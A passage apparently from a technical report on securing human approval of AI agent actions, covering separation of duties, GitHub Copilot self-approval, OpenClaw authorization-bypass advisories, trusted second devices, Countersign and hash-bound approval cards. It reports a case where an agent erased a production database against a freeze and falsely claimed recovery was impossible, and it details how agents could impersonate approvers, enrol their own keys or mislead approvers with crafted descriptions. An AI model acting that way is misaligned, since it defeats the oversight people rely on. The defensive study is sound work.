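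### Separation of duties

Companies had rules against approving one's own requests long before they had AI agents. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (David Clark and David Wilson, 1987) describes how businesses divide a purchase among several people. One authorises the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice and another authorises payment. Someone who could do all four could order from a fictitious company and pay it for nothing. When the steps are divided, the fraud requires several people to conspire.

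The principle is now a standard control, AC-5 in NIST's catalogue of security controls. As reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, AC-5 requires organisations to identify the duties they need to separate and to set access permissions accordingly, in order to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion". It also recommends that the staff who administer access don't administer the audit. On port 7000, the person who grants approval scopes should therefore not be able to edit the log of approvals.

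The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* also recommends considering systems as a whole, since violations can span several of them. For example, an agent could propose a change under one name in a code repository and approve the resulting installation under another name on port 7000. Each system's log would show two different parties.

Separation of duties can be static or dynamic. Under a static rule, some staff may only prepare payments and others may only approve them. Under a dynamic rule, the same person may prepare one payment and approve another, but may not do both for the same payment. Nash and Poland, responding to Clark and Wilson, gave an example of a dynamic policy that businesses use but that the mechanisms in the US government's security criteria of the time couldn't enforce alone. OpenClaw's scopes are static, but the rule against self-approval is dynamic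 because it depends on who made the request. The gateway therefore has to store the requester with each request.

For a small team, the static rule is often enough. If no agent holds the approval scope and the operator never submits proposals, the proposers and approvers don't overlap. The dynamic check is needed when operators also submit proposals, or when the company lets some agents approve other agents' work.

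### GitHub's rules for code changes

GitHub, the code-hosting service, applies separation of duties to pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. A project can require one or more approvals before a merge. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors cannot approve their own pull requests.

GitHub extends this rule to changes by its coding agent, Copilot. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users that if a project requires approvals, their own approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number. An older version of the instructions applied this to the person who had asked Copilot for the pull request and said that someone else must approve it. A developer therefore can't get a change through alone by having an agent write it.

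An author could also get an approval first and add something harmful afterwards. GitHub can dismiss an approval when new code arrives. Projects can also require someone else to approve the latest push (upload of changes). Mergify's *Merge protections honor GitHub's "require approval of most recent push"* (2026) reports that Mergify's merging tool now applies this requirement too. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) reports that GitHub also stopped combining approvals from different pull requests. Until then, a protected branch could in some cases receive changes without any approved pull request.

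Since September 2026, the approver can also be a model. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview feature that lets Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals. It is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. New changes cancel Copilot's approval as they would a person's. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot could automatically review pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent.

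Together, these rules might let Copilot approve its own work. Suppose a project requires one approval, and a developer asks Copilot for a change. The developer's approval doesn't count, but Copilot's might if the administrator has enabled the new feature. The change could then meet the requirement without approval from a second person. GitHub's announcement mentions no exception for Copilot's own pull requests, so an administrator should test this case before relying on the rule. Limiting Copilot's approvals to documentation files, for example, would leave people to approve code changes.

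### The person who gave the agent its task

GitHub's rule raises the question of whether someone who gave an agent its task is independent enough to approve the result. The operator on port 7000 may be the person who told the agent to release version 52.

The rule against self-approval allows the operator to approve, because the line of descent starts with the first agent, which neither started nor controls the operator. The operator also knows better than anyone what the task was, and is well placed to notice if the agent has added a recipient or chosen the wrong server.

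GitHub excludes the developer who is using the agent from approving its change because a required review means that at least one person besides the author has checked it. If the agent is only the developer's tool, the developer is in effect the author and would be approving their own work. GitHub's two-person rule therefore requires a second person whether or not an agent is involved, while the rule against self-approval requires only that an agent not act without a person.

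The task-giver also has some weaknesses as an approver. They want the job finished, and they may share the agent's misunderstanding because their own instruction caused it. They could be dishonest, or someone could have stolen their login. A second approver helps with all of these problems, but must spend time on every action and isn't available to a developer working alone.

The slides from UT Austin reasonably divide actions by consequence. For actions such as sending an email, publishing grades or deploying software, they recommend that one person approve the exact action. For destructive or irreversible ones, such as deleting data or replacing a root key, they recommend two people or an emergency procedure. By this standard, the operator could release version 52 alone if the company can easily restore version 51, but would need a colleague's approval as well to delete the customer database.

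### A confused deputy in OpenClaw

CVE-2026-28473 was a flaw in OpenClaw that let clients decide on approval requests without the approval scope, even though OpenClaw had a correct check for that scope. It affected versions before 2026.2.2 (NVD, 2026).

A client could approve or refuse a pending command in two ways. It could call the decision function directly, for which the gateway required `operator.approvals`, or it could send a chat message that the gateway interpreted as a decision. Sending a chat message required only `operator.write`, which is reasonable for ordinary messages. But the code that handled the message called the decision function through an internal client with the gateway's own privileges, so a client with only `operator.write` could approve or refuse commands.

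The internal client was therefore a confused deputy. The flaw matters for agents because a developer might give the `operator.write` scope to a client that should be able to send messages but not approve anything. Neither NVD's entry nor GitLab's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026) reports that an agent used the flaw.

GitLab's and NVD's severity ratings differ on what privileges an attacker needs to start with. GitLab's score of 7.2 out of 10 assumes high privileges, while NVD's revised entry assumes low ones. GitLab's assumption seems natural if you see every authenticated client as a trusted operator, but NVD's is more realistic for a company that issues limited credentials to its agents.

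Version 2026.2.2 fixed this flaw, but the same kind of mistake occurred elsewhere. OSV's *Gateway operator.write Can Reach Admin-Class Channel Allowlist Persistence via chat.send*, from 30 March 2026, concerns the lists of people allowed to contact an agent. Changing the configuration directly required `operator.admin`, but a client with `operator.write` could change these lists through chat. The message carried the client's scopes, but the code that saved the change ignored them and relied on a general flag that the sender was allowed to use commands. Two similar functions already had the right check. OSV recommends requiring `operator.admin` immediately before the change, and version 2026.3.24 fixed the flaw.

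A second advisory from the same day, GitLab's *Mutating internal /allowlist chat commands missed operator.admin scope enforcement* (2026), describes the same missing check. It also cites earlier advisories about two other chat functions, so, counting CVE-2026-28473, this kind of flaw appeared in at least four places. It recommends checking the remaining functions for the same flaw and testing that callers with `operator.write` fail and callers with `operator.admin` succeed.

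Two more advisories followed on 2 July. GitLab's *Scoped chat.send route inheritance could bypass admin command scope gates* (2026) describes how a request from a client with limited scopes could inherit a route from an outside chat service. OpenClaw then applied the rules for outside messages instead of enforcing the client's limits. Version 2026.5.18 fixed this. GitLab's *OpenClaw's Slack plugin approvals used the exec approver gate for plugin actions* (2026) describes how a Slack user with permission to approve only commands could also approve plugin actions.

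In all these flaws, one of several routes checks the wrong caller, the wrong permission or nothing. Adding a check to each route works only until someone adds a new route without one. The check belongs in the function that records the decision, and it has to use the original caller's identity and scopes.

Suppose the company lets the operator decide on port 7000's requests through the web page, a chat or a phone app. Each route should authenticate the sender and pass that identity to one shared function. The function looks up the stored requester and applies the three conditions before changing the record. If a route passes no identity, the function refuses. The chat connection's own account should have no approval scope, so that a programming mistake there causes a refusal rather than an approval.

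The company can test this by having five callers try each of the three routes: one with no credential, the agent, a sub-agent, the status display and the operator. Only the operator's three tests out of the 15 should succeed. If the company requires a second person, it should also test an operator who submitted the request, who should fail on every route.

### Standing approvals

An operator who chooses "always allow" approves actions that the agent has not yet proposed. This standing approval delegates part of the operator's authority to the agent. It can be sensible for frequent, harmless commands, and it leaves the operator more attention for the rest, but the operator should know how much it covers.

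Kodathala and colleagues propose a strict standard for standing approvals. Each should have a maximum number of uses and an expiry date, and should cover only actions that match every detail the operator approved, except for details it explicitly leaves open within a limit. If an operator lets an agent refund up to $50 to any customer, at most 20 times before Friday, the limit on uses caps the total the agent can pay out without asking again at 20 × $50 = $1,000.

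The standard guards against what Kodathala and colleagues call grant stretching, in which an agent uses an existing approval for a different recipient or a larger amount. They read OpenClaw's code and found that its "allow always" approvals apply to a command's particular arguments and working directory, which is fairly narrow.

Entries that people write themselves can be much broader. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an entry with only a program's path allows every set of arguments, so an entry for Python, which runs whatever code it receives, allows almost anything. The user can add a pattern for the arguments, but it has no effect if a broader entry for the same program remains on the list. With an optional setting turned on, OpenClaw asks each time a command contains code to run directly and doesn't save a standing approval for such commands. Even an entry for one named script is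 broad if the agent can edit the script.

OpenClaw keeps a separate list of approved commands for each agent, so approving a command for one agent doesn't approve it for the others. It also records when each entry was last used, which helps the operator find and remove old ones. Users can override the lists with a setting that prompts for approval of every command.

The rule against self-approval also has to cover creating standing approvals, because an agent that can add an entry to its own approval list can approve a whole class of actions at once. OpenClaw stores these lists in a file on the machine that runs the commands, by default in the user's home directory. The same file can contain a token for the local approval connection. The agent's account should not be able to read or change this file.

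A standing approval can look like an ordinary setting. When Copilot changes a project, GitHub by default waits for a person's approval before running the project's automated workflows, which may have access to secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove this step to get test results sooner. An administrator who removes it approves every future run without seeing the code.

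A credential that works without anyone's approval has the same effect. UT Austin's slides describe a July 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly told the agent to freeze all changes, but the freeze existed only as an instruction to the model, and one credential worked for both the test and production systems. The agent claimed that recovery was impossible, though the data could be restored.

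### When the operator doesn't answer

If an operator is asleep, in a meeting or offline, the gateway should fail closed. According to UT Austin's slides, developers should never treat an operator's unavailability as implied permission.

By default, OpenClaw refuses a command that needs approval if no approval interface is available. An administrator can instead let it run commands on the allowed list, or let it run everything. Letting it run everything is dangerous because the agent's requests then run without approval whenever the interface fails. An agent that could make the interface fail, even by accident, could approve its own actions without sending a decision.

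The agent should learn that the action didn't run, so it doesn't wait indefinitely or assume success. OpenClaw reports refusals to the main agent's session but not to sub-agents. UT Austin's slides recommend also giving the reason, the current state of the system and a new proposal that the agent has prepared but not carried out. An operator who returns in the morning can then decide quickly.

If failing closed means that every unanswered request stops a night's work, the staff will be tempted to switch approvals off. Better remedies are a second operator on call, a narrow standing approval for routine steps, or scheduling consequential actions for working hours. Refusing can also do harm when the action is urgent, for example when the shop needs a security fix at night and the only operator has lost their phone.

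### Emergency access

An emergency procedure, often called "break-glass" access after fire alarms behind glass, lets someone act when normal approval can't be obtained. UT Austin's slides require stronger proof of identity than usual, a log and a review afterwards. The stronger identity check matters because an attacker, or an agent under pressure to finish a task, will also look for the route that skips approval.

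Existing products often provide an exception without all three safeguards. On GitHub, owners and administrators can merge a pull request that has no approval. OpenClaw has a shortcut it calls break-glass, which skips approval only if both the general settings and the settings on the machine running the command already allow everything. If the machine's settings are stricter, OpenClaw still prompts for approval, so the shortcut can't override a stricter policy, but it also doesn't help in an emergency on a well-protected machine.

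For port 7000, the company could keep an emergency credential on a hardware key in a locked cabinet, away from the server and the operator's laptop. A second employee would have to confirm the caller's identity by phone before it could be used. The gateway would immediately notify everyone on the team, accept the credential for one named request, and disable it after an hour. It would also record the event in a log that neither the agent nor the person using the credential can edit, and someone else would review the entry the next working day.

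The agent may report that something is urgent, but it should not be able to start the emergency procedure. Here too, nothing the agent started or controls can hold the emergency credential or confirm the caller's identity. If the staff use the procedure every week, the company should add another operator or change the approval policy.

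## Approving on a device the agent does not control

All the rules for port 7000 depend on the gateway being able to verify that a decision came from the operator. The operator makes that decision on a laptop, which displays the request and holds the token. If an agent takes over the laptop, the gateway receives a valid token with a decision the operator never made. Personal agents often have this control from the start because they run on their owner's computer.

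Breckenridge and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out what kind of second device would prevent this. They call an approval protocol inalienable if the agent can't produce an approval itself, even when it controls the computer the person is using.

### People, platforms and channels

The model starts with a human who makes the decision, a platform (the computer the human uses) and a service that acts on valid approvals. The agent completely controls the platform but not the service, which carries out exactly what the human approved. On port 7000, the laptop would be the platform and the gateway would be the service.

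The parties communicate over channels, and a channel's type determines what the agent can do to the messages on it:

| Channel | Can the agent read messages? | Can the agent forge messages? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure | yes | yes |
| Authentic | yes | no |
| Confidential | no | yes |
| Secure | no | no |

The agent can also delay or drop messages on any channel, so no protocol in this model can guarantee that an approval arrives.

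The approach comes from *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015), which studied people banking or voting online through a compromised computer. Basin and colleagues allowed the server and a trusted device to share keys in advance. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that no party has any secrets at the start, so a protocol also has to establish its keys.

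The human in the model follows simple instructions and can't do cryptography. When the human receives a request to approve a message *m*, such as "install version 52", they decide yes or no and send an approval only if the answer is yes. The model doesn't cover whether the human reads the request carefully, and it assumes that the agent can't press physical buttons.

An approval protocol has three parts. Enroll gives the service a verification key, *vk*, for checking later approvals. Approve(*m*) gives the service a proof, π, that the human approved *m*. Verify(*vk*, *m*, π) returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise.

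The protocol is complete if Verify(*vk*, *m*, π) = 1 whenever nobody interferes, all parties follow the protocol, and the human says yes to *m*. Without this requirement, a service that rejected everything would count as secure.

The protocol is approval-binding if, for every message *m\** and proof π\* that the adversary can produce,

Verify(*vk*, *m\**, π\*) = 1 ⇒ Approved(*m\**) = 1.

Approved(*m\**) = 1 means that the human received a request for *m\** and approved it. The adversary may start any number of approval sessions and even choose the human's answers, but an approval for version 52 must not work for installing version 53. The definition doesn't prevent the agent from using one proof twice, so the service should put a unique number in each message.

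### Why the agent can answer for the operator

Suppose every message between the human and the service passes through the platform. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no complete protocol is then approval-binding. The agent can impersonate the human as follows:

1. It runs a copy of the instructions that the protocol gives the human. The human starts with no secret, so the copy has everything it needs.
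2. During enrolment, the platform gives the copy every message meant for the human and treats the copy's replies as the human's.
3. The agent requests approval of *m\** and sets the copy's decision to yes.
4. The service communicates only with the platform, so it receives exactly what it would have received if a real human had said yes.
5. A complete protocol accepts an honest human's yes, so the service accepts this one too.

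The real human never saw the request, so Approved(*m\**) = 0 and the protocol isn't approval-binding.

More confirmation steps don't help, because the copy can complete them too. The theorem holds even for a human who could do cryptography in their head. A puzzle would help only if people could solve it and the agent couldn't. Breckenridge and colleagues note that such tests are becoming less effective against agents.

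The theorem assumes that the agent controls the platform from enrolment onwards. The support agent that can only cancel orders has far less power than that, but an assessor can rarely show that an agent with a shell under the operator's own account lacks that control.

### What a remembered password changes

Suppose the operator and the service agreed on a password in person before the agent gained control of the laptop. The impossibility proof then no longer applies, because the agent's copy of the operator lacks the password that the real operator knows.

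Having the operator type the password still doesn't make the protocol approval-binding. The agent can display "install version 52", wait for the operator to type the password, and send that password to the service with a request for version 53. It can then reuse it for every later request.

The operator would have to send an answer that depends on both the secret and the action without revealing the secret. Computers do this with cryptography, but people can't do ordinary cryptography in their heads. *Human Computing for Handling Strong Corruptions in Authenticated Key Exchange* (Boldyreva, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes login protocols that include a calculation a person can do. The protocols keep a user's past and future sessions on uncompromised terminals secure even if the user also logs in from a fully compromised one. This would suit someone who occasionally uses a hotel computer.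 It wouldn't help an operator whose only computer is under the agent's control, because that operator has no uncompromised terminal.

A paper sheet of codes can work if the operator only ever approves a few fixed actions. An administrator could assign a different single-use code to each action, such as "restart the shop" and "restore last night's backup". An agent that sees the operator type the restart code still doesn't know the backup code. An ordinary list of one-time passwords is weaker because the agent can use the next password the operator types to approve any action. Basin and colleagues count both kinds of list as trusted devices, so an operator with a code sheet already has a very simple second device.

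### Adding a trusted entity

A trusted entity is a device or place outside the agent's control that takes part in an approval. It could be a phone, a security chip in the platform or a bank branch. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that adding one makes a complete, approval-binding protocol possible if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **The human's side:** the trusted entity can show the human something the agent can't read, or receive something from the human that the agent can't forge.
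- **The service's side:** the trusted entity can receive something from the service that the agent can't read, or send the service something the agent can't forge.

Of the four channel types, the human's side needs either a confidential or secure channel to the human, or an authentic or secure channel from the human. The trusted entity's side needs the same kinds of channel to or from the trusted entity.

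Both conditions are necessary to prevent impersonation. If the condition on the human's side fails, the agent can read whatever the device shows and forge the human's answers, so it can operate the device as if it were the human. If the condition on the service's side fails, the agent can run a copy of the device, and the service will enrol the copy's key instead of the real device's key.

Breckenridge and colleagues construct protocols for each case to show that the conditions are sufficient. In all of these protocols, the device generates a private signing key and a matching public key, which the service uses as *vk*.

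The device can enrol by sending its public key over an authentic channel. If only the channel from the service to the device is protected, the service sends a temporary signing key over it. The device signs its public key with the temporary key, and the service accepts only a public key signed this way.

On a device with a trusted keypad, the human approves an action by entering it there, and the device signs it. A device with only a private screen can instead show the action with a fresh code. The human types both into the platform, which passes them to the device, and the device signs the action if the code matches. The agent sees the code only after the human has approved, and the code works only for that action. A private screen can therefore be enough even if the keyboard is compromised.

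Any enrolment method can be used with any approval method. The proofs assume that the agent can't guess a fresh code or forge a signature, so a real system with short codes also has to limit guesses. They also assume that the holder of each device is known, so a company with several operators has to establish during enrolment which phone belongs to which operator.

### Displays, buttons and keys

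To apply the theorem to a product, a designer has to work out which types of channel the product provides. Breckenridge and colleagues assume a device has a property only if the service can verify it.

On the human's side, they consider the display and the input. A display is private if the agent can't read it, and trusted if the agent can't imitate or cover it. An input is trusted if the agent can't operate it. A trusted keypad meets the condition by itself if the human can enter the whole action on it. A trusted button signals only that the human agreed to something, so the device also needs a trusted display. Otherwise the platform could show version 52 while the device signs version 53.

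Accessibility services, which help people with disabilities use their phones, let one app read other apps' windows and tap or type in them. Agents that operate phones commonly use these services. A tap on the screen therefore doesn't count as trusted input, but a fingerprint does, because the sensor sends its reading directly to secure hardware.

For the service, the signing key matters most. Key attestation uses a certificate that chains back to the device's manufacturer or the operating system's vendor to show that a genuine device generated the key. The certificate can also show whether the key can be copied off the device. Without attestation, the service receives a public key but can't tell whether the private key is on the operator's phone or with the agent.

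WebAuthn is the main standard for signing in with such keys. Its third version became a finished web standard on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. A website registers a public key from the user's authenticator, which may be a phone, a computer or a separate security key. To check the user later, the website sends a challenge. The authenticator signs its own data together with a hash of browser data that includes the challenge and the site's origin.

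W3C's *Web Authentication* makes authenticators responsible for getting the user's consent to each operation and lets them prove their properties through attestation. An approval service can put a hash of the action in the challenge so that the signature covers the action. But Kodathala and colleagues point out that the authenticator doesn't display the challenge. The user sees only what the page shows, so a WebAuthn signature alone doesn't prove that the user saw the right action.

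The service also needs to take care when enrolling keys. Kodathala and colleagues checked their approval gateway with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. When they dropped the assumption that only the device's owner could enrol the first key, Tamarin found that an agent could enrol its own key for a user who had none and then approve its own requests. Their gateway prevents this by requiring a one-time token that reaches the user by a separate route.

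The theorem requires a protected channel, but not necessarily a manufacturer's certificate. A small company could have an administrator copy the public key from the operator's phone in person and enter it into the gateway from a machine the agent can't reach. The company would then know which device the key came from, but not whether the operator could copy the private key elsewhere. Breckenridge and colleagues mention in-person arrangements but leave them out of their classification of devices.

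### Which methods qualify

The table shows how well the main approval methods meet the two conditions. The last column gives the level of protection. Protection is strong if it holds even when the operator wants the agent to approve, and weak if it depends on the operator not cooperating.

| Method | Human's side | Service's side | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code by email or text message | Fails: an agent may read the code, and the user types it into the platform | Fails: there is no key to attest | none |
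| Authenticator-app code | Fails: the app doesn't show the action, and the user types the code into the platform | Fails: the agent can copy the secret at enrolment | none |
| Push approval in Duo Mobile | Met, on favourable assumptions | Fails: the service gets no proof of where the key is | none |
| Security key without a display | Fails: the platform describes the action | Met | none |
| Ledger hardware wallet, key fixed in the device | Met | Met | strong |
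| The same wallet, key derived from the recovery phrase | Met | Met only if the user doesn't copy the key | weak |
| Countersign | Met | Met | strong |

Emailed codes fail because, as the wallet experiment showed, the agent may be able to read the inbox. Authenticator apps generate codes on the phone, but they use a secret that the service usually displays as a QR code on the platform during set-up. An agent that sees it can generate the same codes. Each code also works for any action during its short lifetime.

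Duo Mobile, Cisco's login app, can show a request for an arbitrary action and ask for a fingerprint. Breckenridge and colleagues assume in its favour that its signature covers the displayed action and requires the fingerprint. It still fails on the service's side, because enrolment relies on an activation code shown on the platform, and an agent that reads this code can enrol its own key. Duo may now check keys on Android, but it doesn't document this. A service willing to trust Duo's checks could get strong protection on Android if it turned off fallbacks such as text messages, but it would have no proof to show anyone else.

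A security key such as a YubiKey can attest its key and requires a physical touch, but it has no screen, so the touch could approve anything the platform sends. World, a company that lets people prove they are human with an iris scan, has a package that lets humans approve agents' actions. The published version shows them a summary written by the agent, and it doesn't check that the returned proof is for the requested action.

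Hardware wallets are small devices that keep cryptocurrency keys away from the user's computer. The Ledger Nano X has its own screen and buttons, and a chip that can attest its key. The table's verdict is based on what the hardware can do, but a company would have to write an approval app for it because Ledger's current apps don't do this. Wultra's Talisman, a USB token with a screen and keypad, also gives strong protection, but banks and other companies issue it to their own customers.

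A method marked "none" can still stop many agents. If a text message describes the action and arrives on a phone that the agent can't read, the agent has to trick the operator instead of copying the code. The method is marked "none" because the service has no evidence that the phone is out of the agent's reach. An operator who knows where the phone is and what runs on it can reasonably treat the method as offering some protection.

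### When the operator wants the agent to approve

Some operators will want to give their approval power to the agent, perhaps because they are tired of interruptions or hope to blame the agent if something goes wrong. If the signing key is weakly protected, an operator can do this by copying it into software that the agent controls. The service then can't tell the agent's approvals from the operator's. The operator can also deny approving a particular action, because the agent could have produced the same proof.

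The two Ledger rows in the table show that protection depends on the key as well as the device. A cryptocurrency owner needs to recover their money if the wallet breaks, so the device gives them a recovery phrase from which other software can recreate the key. The phrase also lets the owner give the key to an agent. Strong protection requires a key that nobody can extract, and an attestation that it can't be extracted.

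A developer who only wants to control their own agent needs only weak protection, since they have no reason to defeat it, but a bank that requires an employee to approve every large transfer needs strong protection. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that strong protection could also provide evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight but doesn't specify how to prove it.

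Even with strong protection, an operator could approve everything without reading it. They could also hand the phone to a colleague, unless it checks the operator's biometrics for every approval. They could even build a machine to press the button, but they could hardly claim afterwards that the agent did this without their knowledge.

### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign to show that an ordinary phone can provide strong protection. The prototype's core consists of about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each of its Android and iPhone apps. An approval works like this:

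1. At enrolment, the app generates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware. The phone requires a fingerprint or face scan each time the key signs.
2. The app sends the public key to the service with attestation evidence tied to a fresh challenge. The service checks that the evidence leads back to Google or Apple and that it comes from the genuine app.
3. When an action needs approval, the app displays its text.
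4. The operator reads the text and uses the fingerprint or face sensor to approve it.
5. The key signs exactly the text on the screen, and the service verifies the signature before acting.

The approval request can travel to the phone over an insecure channel. If the agent replaces version 52 with version 53 on the way, the phone displays version 53 and the operator can refuse it. A signature for one version isn't valid for the other.

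Countersign depends on the phone's operating system to keep other apps from changing the approval screen. On Android, the app blocks overlays and checks that nothing covers its window. The secure hardware can confirm that a fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen at the time. Android once had a feature, Protected Confirmation, that drew the prompt in secure hardware and signed the displayed message. Android's developers deprecated it because few apps used it and it took a lot of work to maintain.

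The evidence is weaker on an iPhone. Google's Play Integrity reports whether an Android phone is running an unmodified system, but Apple's App Attest gives no equivalent report. The service therefore has to assume that nobody has jailbroken the iPhone, which would remove Apple's restrictions on what software it runs. On Android, the attestation also proves that the hardware requires a fingerprint or face scan for each signature, whereas on an iPhone only the app reports this, and its report is reliable only if the operating system is intact.

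Attestation shows the phone's state at one moment. Countersign requests a new Play Integrity verdict for every approval, but the verdict can miss a kernel attack that happened after the phone last started. An iPhone's system could have been compromised at any time since enrolment without the service detecting it. The service also has to trust Google or Apple to issue certificates honestly, and an outage at either can prevent new phones from enrolling.

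The prototype doesn't handle key recovery. An operator who loses the phone can't restore the key from a backup, because strong protection requires that the operator never have direct access to the key. Any recovery process must be as secure as the original enrolment. If the company lets the operator register a new phone through an emailed link, an agent that can read the email could register its own device.

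### When a second device makes a difference

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether approval on a separate phone stops more attacks than confirmation on the agent's own machine. Their gateway runs on another host and sends approval requests to a page on the user's phone, where a passkey signs the decision. For comparison, they showed the same information on the agent's host, without a second device or a signature.

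The phone made no measurable difference. The two designs gave the same results in 137 of 140 combinations of attack scenario and simulated approver. They also matched in every test based on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads.

The three combinations that differed all involved an agent trying to reuse an approval for a different recipient. The researchers attribute the difference to an option to "allow similar" actions, which only the phone design offered. For a simulated approver who missed some changes, the option cut the attack's success rate from 0.20 to zero, because the gateway's limits blocked the new recipient. For a careless approver, the option raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70, because one approval also covered later actions.

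This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the tests never let the agent tamper with the host's display. Trusted code drew the confirmation, and the agent couldn't alter or answer it. In Breckenridge and colleagues' terms, the host already contained a trusted entity, so the phone only added another. Kodathala and colleagues say this made the two designs equivalent "by construction".

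The tests also used simulated approvers, so they don't show whether people notice more when approving on a separate phone. Neither paper measures how often agents take over a host's display. The theorem shows that an agent controlling the whole host could approve its own actions, but not how likely an agent is to gain that control.

A confirmation on the agent's host is enough if the agent can't draw over it, click it or change the program behind it. An agent that has only a few narrow tools or runs in a well-configured sandbox may meet this condition. A second device is worth the trouble when the agent runs under the operator's own account or might break out of its sandbox. It also helps when someone else has to verify an approval later, because the device's signature provides evidence that a plain click doesn't.

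Approval on a phone can't block an action that the agent can carry out without the service, just as a separate gateway can't block one while the agent still holds the production password. To require approval before a personal agent deletes files on the laptop, the operator would have to put the files behind a service that checks the signature and that the agent can't change.

On port 7000, the deployment agent runs on the server and the operator approves or rejects its actions from a laptop, which is already a separate device. The company should first use the audit to confirm that the agent can't reach the laptop, for example through a shared login or a remote-support tool. If it can, or if the operator also runs a personal agent on the laptop, approvals should move to a phone. The company should enrol the phone in person, turn off emailed and texted codes, and require a second employee to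 confirm any replacement phone.

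## Tying an approval to one exact action

Suppose the operator on port 7000 now uses a phone that the agent can't touch to approve installations. The phone shows "Install version 52, which fixes the checkout page", and the operator agrees. If the agent wrote that sentence, the operator has approved only a description, which may not match what gets installed. Even an accurate description isn't enough if the gateway records only that request 318 was approved, because the agent may be able to change the request before the gateway acts on it.

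In both cases the approval comes from the operator, so moving the channel further from the agent doesn't help. The first case calls for trusted rendering, in which code outside the agent's reach generates what the operator sees from the action itself. The second calls for effect binding, which makes the approval valid only for the action the operator approved.

### A blind copy that the agent leaves out

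Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent prepares the email but adds a blind copy to an address the attacker controls. The agent's description for the approver correctly gives the file, the boss's address and the subject line, but omits the blind copy.

An approver who sees only this description can't catch the attack, however carefully they read it. The gateway can instead build an approval card from the email call. The card's title lists both addresses, a note below gives the number of recipients as two, and the agent's description appears at the bottom in a box marked as untrusted.

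The researchers showed both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the description and refused the card. One approved the description because "The action matches the user's request exactly", then refused the card because of the blind copy.

### The European payment rule

Banks faced a similar problem with payment codes. A code that proves only that the customer is present will authorise any payment, including one that a thief has altered. According to Kodathala and colleagues, European rules from 2018 require the code for a remote payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either must invalidate the code. A code for paying €40 to an electricity company therefore cannot be used to send €4,000 to someone else.

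The amount and payee are most of what matters in a payment, but an agent's actions vary more. An email can do harm through its body, its attachments or an extra recipient, so the approval has to cover every argument of the call.

### From a tool call to a signature

Kodathala and colleagues call their phone-approval gateway ASU (Agent Step-Up). They say that none of its cryptography is new and that others had already specified similar designs. An approval works like this:

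1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call, with an explanation if it wants to add one.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in canonical form, a single standard way of writing each action, and computes a hash of the result.
3. The gateway's policy allows the call, refuses it or demands approval. If it demands approval, the gateway stores the canonical form and gives the agent only a reference number.
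4. The operator opens a page that the gateway serves directly to their phone. The page shows a card generated from the stored form.
5. If the operator agrees, the phone signs a value that depends on the hash.
6. The gateway verifies the signature and marks the request as approved.
7. When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored call. If the agent sends the arguments again and their hash differs, the gateway refuses and nothing runs.

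The canonical form is necessary because even a small change to a text gives it a different hash. Two programs may write the same email with the recipient and subject in a different order, which would otherwise produce two hashes. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes another control layer for agents, likewise requires actions with the same meaning to have identical representations, whatever framework or protocol they come from. ASU also writes file paths out in full, puts email addresses in lower case and splits shell commands into separate arguments. If a tool has declared which arguments it takes, the gateway refuses any call that includes others.

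Let Δ be the canonical form of the call and JCS the standard that turns structured data into one fixed text. The hash is

h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)),

and the phone signs a challenge containing

c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, h, id, nonce, g})).

The tag identifies the format, and *id* is the reference number. The nonce is a random value the gateway uses only once, and *g* is the hash of any standing approval the operator grants at the same time. The fields have to stay separate in the text. If the gateway joined them directly, number 31 followed by nonce 85 would give the same text as number 318 followed by nonce 5, and one signature would be valid for both requests.

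### Single use and expiry

The reference number and the nonce make each signed value unique, so a signature for one refund isn't valid for another that is otherwise identical. Without them, the two refunds could have the same hash. The gateway also has to check an approval and mark it as used in a single database operation. If these are separate steps, two copies of a request that arrive together may both pass the check before the gateway marks the approval as used.

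An expiry time limits how far circumstances can change between the decision and the action. The sample approval in the slides from UT Austin expires after 15 minutes. The program in the slides also checks the circumstances again just before it acts. In their example, a request for a make-up quiz contains the student's number, the opening and closing times, a hash of the questions, and two preconditions, that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it isn't published yet. If anything has changed, the program stops and prepares a new request.

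The same technique fixes a weakness on port 7000. The agent may be able to replace the package labeled "version 52" with a different one under the same label. Request 318 should contain the package's hash, the server it will go to, and the version now running there. The gateway checks all three immediately before it installs anything.

### What belongs on the card

A card generated from the call can still mislead, because the agent chose the call's arguments. Kodathala and colleagues tested several such attacks. An agent can use invisible characters to push the harmful part of a command off the screen, or give an argument a name that looks like one of the gateway's own labels. Two different actions can also produce the same card, for example if the card displays the text "true" and the logical value *true* the same way.

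ASU's card shows invisible characters, puts quotation marks around text, and warns when it shortens a long value. Names the agent chose appear in a separate section with a fixed prefix. The title lists every recipient, and the card flags commands that contain code to run directly.

The agent's explanation is in a separate box that is closed by default, labelled as untrusted and excluded from the hash. It can include information that isn't in the call, such as why a customer is due a refund, but the operator has to decide from the rest of the card. In the researchers' formal model, an operator who relied on the explanation instead could approve a payment of 500 to an attacker while believing it was 5 to Alice, and the signature would still be valid for the payment of 500.

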